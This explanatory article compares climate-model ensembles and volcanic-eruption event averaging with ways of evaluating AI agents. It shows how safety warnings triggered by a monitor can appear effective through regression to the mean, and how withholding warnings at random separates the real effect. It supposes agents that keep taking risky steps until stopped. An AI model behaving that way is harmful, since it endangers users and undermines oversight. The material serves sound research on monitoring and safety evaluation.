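D'Agostino and colleagues show results from a 100-member ensemble in which scientists at the Max Planck Institute simulated an eruption in June 1991. In the strongest version, the eruption released 40 million tonnes of sulphur, more than four times as much as Pinatubo. With a standard deviation of 1°C, as above, 100 simulations with the eruption and 100 without would give a standard error of 0.14°C. The scientists can lower this error further by running more simulations, an option that people studying past eruptions don't have.

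Climate modelers also control the size, place and date of a simulated eruption, so they can change one at a time. The simulated El Niño response depends on all three, which may be one reason why an average over very different real eruptions shows so little.

But an ensemble measures the effect in the model, and the Earth may respond differently. If a model gets Pacific winds wrong, all 100 members share the error. Comparing several models helps. Zhu and colleagues averaged simulations from each of 11 models over 12 eruptions, and at least four models showed no significant El Niño response in the first year, even with the relative measure. An average over 12 eruptions is still noisy, so these models could have the same modest response as the others.

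### Two arms resemble an ensemble

An AI evaluation with two arms, run in random order, has the same design as a simulated ensemble. The control arm measures what happens without the intervention, so researchers don't have to guess.

Pooling AI runs is therefore like averaging over eruptions only in that both use many repetitions to reduce noise. The table also includes a harder case, in which a warning appears partway through an agent's work and there is no separate control arm.

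| | Averaging over eruptions | AI evaluation with two arms | Averaging over warnings within AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What repeats | Eruptions, a few per century | Runs, as many as the budget allows | Warnings, whenever something triggers them |
| Control | Random years without an eruption | The same scenarios without the intervention | Other moments in the same or similar runs |
| Dependence over time | Each year resembles the one before | Little, if every run starts from a fresh copy | Each step depends on earlier ones |
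| Uneven events | Eruptions differ in size, place and season | The intervention is the same, but scenarios differ | The warning is the same, but arrives in different situations |
| Timing errors | Dates can be wrong by a year or more | None, if the intervention is there from the start | Small, if the log shows when the model received the warning |
| Freedom to choose events | Size, period and treatment of eruptions close together | Scenarios, exclusions and judge | Trigger, window and which warnings count |

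Errors in eruption dates blur an average over eruptions. Two databases that He and colleagues used date what appears to be the same eruption to 1227 and 1230, and another to 1341 and 1345. If a response lasts one year and a third of the dates are wrong, a third of the response ends up in the wrong years. Zhu and colleagues used dates that other researchers had adjusted by up to two years to maximise the cooling outside the tropics. This could bias the result if that cooling is related to El Niño. Aligning each AI run on whichever step was followed by the largest improvement would introduce a much more serious bias.

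Using two arms reduces the other problems, but not researchers' freedom to choose events. Evaluators can switch between lists of scenarios, just as climate scientists can switch between lists of eruptions.

An evaluation with two arms also shares the main weakness of an ensemble, because its scenarios are only a model of real use.

### When event averaging fits AI systems

Event averaging doesn't appear to be an established method for testing AI agents, so the case for it is based on reasoning rather than results. It makes most sense when an intervention happens at a particular moment and there is no control arm. For example, an agent working for hours might receive a warning at step 140, or a company might change the system prompt of an AI system that thousands of people use and have only the logs from before and after.

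If the company makes the change for everyone on the same day, it has one event, however many conversations it records. Something else that happened that week, such as a new type of customer arriving or the provider updating the model, could also explain a change in the results. If the company instead makes the change for 12 customers on 12 different dates, it can align their logs on those dates and average across the customers. Customers still waiting for the change show what would have happened without it. Choosing the order at random makes this comparison fairer, since the company might otherwise start with the customers having the most trouble.

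In a long run, the step at which a warning appears takes the place of the event date. The evaluator takes, for example, the 20 steps before and after each warning and averages them across runs. Each run counts as one independent unit because the steps within it affect each other.

First, several warnings may come close together, so the steps before the second warning already contain the effect of the first. Climate scientists have the same problem with volcanic eruptions. When two eruptions happened within ten years of each other, He and colleagues kept only the second and compared the climate after it with the five years before the first. This reduced their list from 17 eruptions to 12. For AI agents, it is often simpler to use only the first warning in each run.

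The second complication is that an agent may finish or give up soon after a warning, whereas the climate record continues after an eruption. If the riskiest runs end early, the later columns of the average contain mainly safer runs, and the rate of risky steps falls even if no agent changed its behaviour. The evaluator can avoid this by counting risky steps per warning over a fixed window, including runs that ended within it. An agent that gives up then counts as safe, so the evaluator also has to report how many tasks the agents completed.

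### A useless warning that seems to work

The most serious problem arises when the agent's own behaviour triggers the warning. In another invented case, each step an agent takes has an independent 5% chance of being risky. A monitor sends a warning, which has no effect, as soon as three of the last ten steps have been risky.

The evaluator aligns the runs at the warning and averages them. In the ten steps before the warning, exactly 30% of steps are risky, because that rate triggers the warning. Afterwards the rate is 5%, its usual level. The average falls by 25 points, and a chart of it would make the warning look very effective.

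This is *regression to the mean*. The monitor picks out moments when the agent has been unusually risky, but here that happened only by chance, so the next steps are risky at the usual rate. With a 5% rate, about 41% of 200-step runs would contain such a cluster, so the evaluator would collect plenty of examples.

More data would make the false result look more convincing, and so would the climate scientists' test against random dates. With 100 warnings, the drop would be about 25 standard errors larger than expected by chance around random steps, because random steps rarely follow a cluster of risky ones. The test correctly rules out an ordinary fluctuation, but it can't distinguish the effect of the warning from the effect of the rule that triggered it. Volcanic eruptions don't have this problem as long as the state of the Pacific doesn't influence when they happen.

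In practice, the warning may cause part of the fall. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions might keep taking risky steps until something stops it. Without a warning, its rate would then stay high, so a fall to 5% would be an effect of the warning. The log of warned runs looks the same whether or not the warning caused the fall.

#### Withholding the warning at random

The evaluator can separate them by randomizing the warning. Each time the monitor detects three risky steps in ten, the software records the moment and sends the warning with a probability of one half. The moments with and without a warning all follow a cluster of risky steps, so both groups regress to the mean to the same extent. Any later difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from the warning.

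| Invented case | Risky steps before the trigger | Afterwards, with the warning | Afterwards, without it | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, useless warning | 30% | 5% | 5% | None |
| Independent steps, warning halves the risk | 30% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Persistent risk, warning works | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

The first and last cases look identical until the evaluator withholds some warnings. In the second, a before-and-after comparison would put the warning's effect at 27.5 points, 11 times its true effect of 2.5.

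Detecting that 2.5-point effect with 80% power takes about 46 triggers in each group, if the evaluator counts the 20 steps after each trigger. About 38% of 200-step runs would trigger the monitor early enough, so the team would need roughly 240 runs. Steps in real runs are rarely independent, so the team should plan for more runs than this.

In a test environment, the team may do better by saving the complete state of a run when the monitor triggers, then continuing from that state ten times with the warning and ten times without. This reproduces the climate ensemble almost exactly, with the same history up to the event and two conditions after it. The method doesn't work if the agent is dealing with real people or websites, because the team can't return them to their earlier state.

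Withholding a safety warning in deployment could also let an agent do harm. The company could restrict the experiment to low-risk tasks. It could also compare two versions of the warning instead of withholding it, though that would show only which version works better. A third option is to withhold the warning in only 10% of cases. The comparison would still be fair, but detecting the effect in the second invented case would take about three and a half times as many triggers.

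If the company can't withhold any warnings, it can apply the monitor's rule to logs from before the warnings existed and find the steps where the rule would have triggered one. In the first invented case, the same fall from 30% to 5% would appear in those old runs, showing that the warning did nothing. This is weaker evidence than withholding warnings at random would provide, because the model, the users and the tasks may all have changed since then.
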